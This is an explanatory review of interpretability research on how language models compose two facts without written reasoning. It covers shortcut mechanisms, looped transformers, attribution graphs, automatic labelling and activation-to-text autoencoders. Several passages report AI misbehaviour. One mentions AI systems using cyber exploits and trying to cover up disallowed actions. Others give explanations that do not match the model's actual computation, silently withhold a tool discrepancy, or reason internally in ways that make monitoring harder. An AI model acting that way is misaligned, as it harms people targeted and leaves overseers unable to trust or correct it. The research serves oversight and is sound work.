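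The full GPT-2-style model produced similar patterns, including a similar drop in accuracy when each subject had up to nine first-hop relations instead of one. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard transformers tend to solve these tasks by shortcut too. A high two-hop score on invented facts can therefore come from a learned shortcut, even if the subject and answer never appeared together in training. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy on harder versions of the tasks. With these changes, the activations for "a, r₁" also moved closer to those for b, which looks more like using b as an intermediate step.

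### Why knowing both hops is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, asked which of the two facts causes the trouble. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, together with 273,600 two-hop questions. The two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts. The model learned the remaining 5% as single facts but never practised them as part of a chain. The table compares its results on new questions with those of a "looped" model described below:

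| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in chains | Practised in chains | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised in chains | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised in chains | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model can use a fact it was trained on only in isolation as the first step of a chain, but not as the last step.

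To see why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's activation at layer 5, where the bridge is clearly present, with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it didn't, so the model had come to represent the entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. Accuracy rose at about the same time, initially for practised facts and later for unpractised first facts.

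Failures on second facts that the model has only learned in isolation arise in the upper layers. When the model learns a fact this way, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, an operation that a simple linear map reproduces almost exactly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must use the bridge entity to look up the second fact, which they haven't been trained to do with that fact. When the researchers retrained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, presenting the entities and relations as activations instead of words, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially.

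The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so every fact is available in the second pass, and training pushes the model to represent the bridge in a form those layers can use. At the end of the first pass, the bridge's activation had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the embedding of the bridge as an ordinary input word, compared with 0.35 at the same layer of the standard model. Looping also raised accuracy on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, to 62–79% on the two kinds that had failed.

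Looping doesn't always solve the problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a looped transformer in which the bridge was readable before the second pass began, but the model still composed facts imperfectly because the bridge's representation didn't match the form the second pass needed as input. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested an ordinary looped transformer and DiscoLoop on questions whose bridge appeared in no two-hop training example, and both models got almost none right. This was probably a harder test than the one on the 5% of held-out facts, where nearly every entity would have served as a bridge in some training question.

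Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which the model receives words. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on the final answer. When training covered every token, as it normally does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, although the model could still recall both facts separately. Ordinary training may therefore not preserve a model's ability to use the bridge, even when the bridge has the right form.

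### Comparing the explanations

The experiments leave four main explanations for failed composition, and more than one could apply to the same model:

| Explanation | Results in its favour | Results it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Too few layers remain after the bridge appears | Back-patching corrects many failures; longer chains need more layers | Looped models can still fail with the bridge ready before the second pass |
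| The later layers don't store the second fact | Back-patching; looping helps with unpractised second facts | Storing invented facts in the right order didn't help |
| The bridge has the wrong form to serve as an input | Writing the bridge down helps; retraining the upper layers and passing the bridge as an embedding help | Accuracy declined under every-token training despite the right form |
| The model learns only direct associations | Facts from separate documents fail to combine; a one-layer model can imitate two hops | One invented and one real fact can combine; swapping the country changes the capital |

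Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for a depth limit in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two to four hops and found that the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. A model with enough layers for two hops may therefore still fail because it was trained on too little data.

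Models also fail when the prompt supplies the facts, which storage in the wrong layers can't explain. In *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt gave three people's birth years and named other people born in the same year as each of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Even the largest transformers were right only about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, although nearly all models answered the one-hop version perfectly. The models didn't need to retrieve the facts from their weights, so they must have had trouble combining them.

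The models that Yang and colleagues tested did much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Depth alone can't explain this gap either, since a model has the same number of layers for both. The mismatch between input and output might explain some of it. Training text often states a country's capital, currency or language, so models are trained heavily on using countries as inputs. Years probably appear more often as answers than as starting points for questions.

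Some newer models can combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps, which rules out the strongest version of any of these explanations, that transformers can't do this at all. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 7% for Opus 4. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Of a selection of problems that Sol handles badly, Astra does well on some and fails on others.

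These scores don't show which obstacle the newer models overcame, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. But adding filler text after the question nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop accuracy. Filler gives the model more token positions but no more layers, so a shortage of layers can't have been the only reason for its failures.

Interventions could help identify the cause of a particular failure. Suppose a model represents Texas on the Dallas question but answers "Houston". A researcher could use back-patching to copy the model's own Texas activation to an earlier layer. If that produced "Austin", the model had probably represented Texas too late, or its later layers lacked the second fact. If it didn't, the researcher could replace the copied activation with the one that the word "Texas" produces at that layer in a one-hop prompt. If that produced "Austin", the model had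 probably represented Texas in a form that its fact-recalling layers couldn't use.

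## Applying the test to many prompts and to deployed models

Researchers need results from many questions to say how a model usually answers two-hop questions, but attribution graphs are slow to read. According to Birardi and Paulo, a graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma 2 (2B) routinely has 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret it. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take one person about a year of full-time work. Deployed models also receive much longer prompts than the Dallas sentence.

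### What a quarter of the prompts can show

Many graphs can't be interpreted at all. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. They call their published cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

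This selection can distort an estimate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 through the bridge and 50 by a shortcut, and a researcher can interpret 20 of the bridge graphs and 5 of the shortcut graphs. The bridge then appears in 80% of the interpretable graphs, although the model used it on only half of the questions. The bias could also favor shortcuts. Errors build up along a path, so a direct route from Dallas to Austin may be easier to trace than one through Texas. Correcting for the bias requires knowing how the route affects the chance of getting an interpretable graph.

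Failing to find a step is also weak evidence that the model didn't take it. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem when they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Haiku wrote the line ending in that word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the transcoder may have had no features for the words it planned.

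Suppose, again with invented figures, that a graph shows the bridge on 60% of the questions where the model uses it and on 5% of those where it doesn't. A researcher who initially thinks both routes are equally likely should be 92% confident that the model used the bridge if the graph shows it. If the graph doesn't show it, the probability that the model used it falls only to 30%.

The best way to avoid selection bias is to choose the questions in advance and report every result, including those with unreadable graphs. Patel and colleagues came close to this by tracing 100 questions about capitals in Gemma, which was practical because software did the labelling.

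### Labelling graphs automatically

Birardi and Paulo automate the labelling with a method they call probe prompting. A language model first lists the main concepts in the original prompt and, if available, in the answer. For the Dallas question, these include Dallas, Texas and capital. It then writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature is most active in each probe and uses fixed thresholds to assign the feature one of four roles:

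| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Peaks on the same content word every time | Texas |
| Semantic concept | Peaks on a small family of related words | The word with the strongest peak |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt | (containing) related |
| Say X | Peaks on words like "is" or "the" near a particular content word, in the later half of the model | Say (Austin) |

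Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The probes help because a single prompt often leaves a feature's role unclear. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks at "is" and could be a detector for that word. On the probes, it peaks at "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)".

A researcher can trace every label back to the threshold that produced it. The labels also don't depend on a feature's connections in the graph, so the method can't label a feature "Texas" just because it sits between "Dallas" and "Austin".

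On Gemma's Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human-labelled graph. But the annotators had grouped only 21 features, and grouping more features raises both scores even if the labels are wrong.

Swaps are a better test of the labels. In the test that redirected the other 49 states' questions to "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Both conditions used automatic labels for the suppressed state, so the test compares software with people only on the Dallas graph, where the software did about as well.

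They had developed the method on state capitals, so they then applied it unchanged to three other kinds of two-hop question. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer:

| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
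| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels beat random features on every kind of question, but their success rate varied widely. The rate for paintings may be low because the labels were wrong, the transcoder lacked the right features, or Gemma couldn't recall some of the painters, so it doesn't show that Gemma usually takes a shortcut on those questions.

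The high rates don't show that Gemma uses the bridge either, because they include swaps that changed the subject or the answer itself, some at strengths found by trial and error. To test whether Gemma uses the bridge, researchers would need the success rate for swapping only the bridge, at one strength fixed in advance. Birardi and Paulo ran bridge-only swaps for every pair and have released their intervention data, so researchers should be able to calculate at least part of this without new experiments.

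Another limitation of probe prompting is that a language model writes the probes, so they test for obvious concepts, such as Texas for a prompt about Dallas. If Gemma reached "Austin" by a less obvious route, perhaps through an association with Texan politics, the method might leave the features involved among the 724 ungrouped ones or give them a misleading name. Checking a random sample of ungrouped features by hand would give some idea of how often this happens.

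### Comparing the route with the model's explanation

People who use a deployed model see its explanations but not its internal features. When researchers have traced how those features led to an answer, they can check whether the model's explanation matches.

Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59. In Haiku's attribution graph, one path estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

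The comparison is harder for two-hop questions because the standard explanation describes the same steps a researcher hopes to find. If a model is asked how it got "Austin", its explanation will probably include Texas whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step. One matching explanation is therefore not evidence that the model can report its own steps.

A useful comparison needs some questions where replacing the bridge changes the answer and some where other tests point to a direct link. If the model's explanations mention the bridge equally often in both groups, they don't track whether it used the bridge.

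Another test would be to change the bridge without changing the answer. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A researcher replaces France with Germany in the activations, and the model still answers "the euro". The researcher then stops intervening and asks how the model got its answer. If it mentions France, it has probably reconstructed an explanation from the question. If it mentions Germany, that information must have come from the altered activations, because nothing in the question or the answer would suggest Germany. A question about the capital wouldn't work, because the model could infer Germany from its own answer, "Berlin". But the researcher could use that question beforehand to confirm that the swap takes effect.

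### Why unwritten steps matter more now

These comparisons are becoming more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 far outperforms earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and has been available to all users since November, so this ability is probably available beyond the organisations with access to Mythos.

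Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is concerned that people who monitor models only by reading their text will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally.

More capable models are also better subjects for two-hop tests, because they can answer more questions like the one about Haydn and iridium. Researchers then don't need to rely as much on familiar facts.

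### A change in research priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that over the past year the team has substantially shifted its focus to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

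One reason is the concern that models may do reasoning they don't write down. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, including by using cyber exploits against real people and systems and by trying to cover up disallowed actions. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically.

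Neither announcement undermines the Dallas result, and causal tests still have a role in the new programme. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. An intervention can help test whether a particular belief caused an action, much as it can help test whether Texas led to "Austin". A full attribution graph of a long transcript is probably impractical, but it might be practical to graph the few tokens where the model made its decision.

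Some researchers are more optimistic about breaking models down into parts they can understand. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

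If the same holds for language models, researchers could trace two-hop questions through neurons on a large scale without transcoders. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The evidence from two-hop questions is less encouraging so far, since the labelling system of Patel and colleagues placed only about a fifth of the neurons in Gemma 2 (2B) in a group. That model is small, though, and a better labelling system might have made sense of more of its neurons. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, researchers would still need swaps to find which ones the answer depended on.

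### Reading activations as text

Translating activations into ordinary sentences takes less work when there are many prompts to examine. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from that text alone. They train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. In the Claude models they studied, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

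The training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the texts contain many false ones. For example, the verbalizer's text for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

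For a two-hop question, a text that mentions Texas would be a good reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't show that the model used Texas, and might not even show that the model represented it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it can probably recall that Dallas is in Texas. If it recovers "Dallas" from an activation, it could add "Texas" by recalling that fact. This is less of a risk with the Jacobian lens, which applies a fixed linear map, or with its improved version, the J++ lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found the J++ lens more reliable at revealing intermediate variables. The autoencoders also read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, by which point the model may already have finished using the bridge entity.

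Researchers can use the texts to design interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text for the end of the rabbit couplet's first line, replacing references to rabbits, habits and carrots with references to mice, houses and cheese. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

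They point out that this edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, much as a California swap could insert some of "Sacramento". Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included the information that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. For the Dallas question, a researcher could change "Texas" to "California" in a text that mentions neither capital. The reconstructor might still add a trace of "Sacramento", so the researcher would also need to compare this swap with a direct swap of the answer at different depths.

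Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the texts to form hypotheses and then testing these with other methods, which may take more resources. They did this after giving Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing "ends with 91" features that were active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its reply, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.
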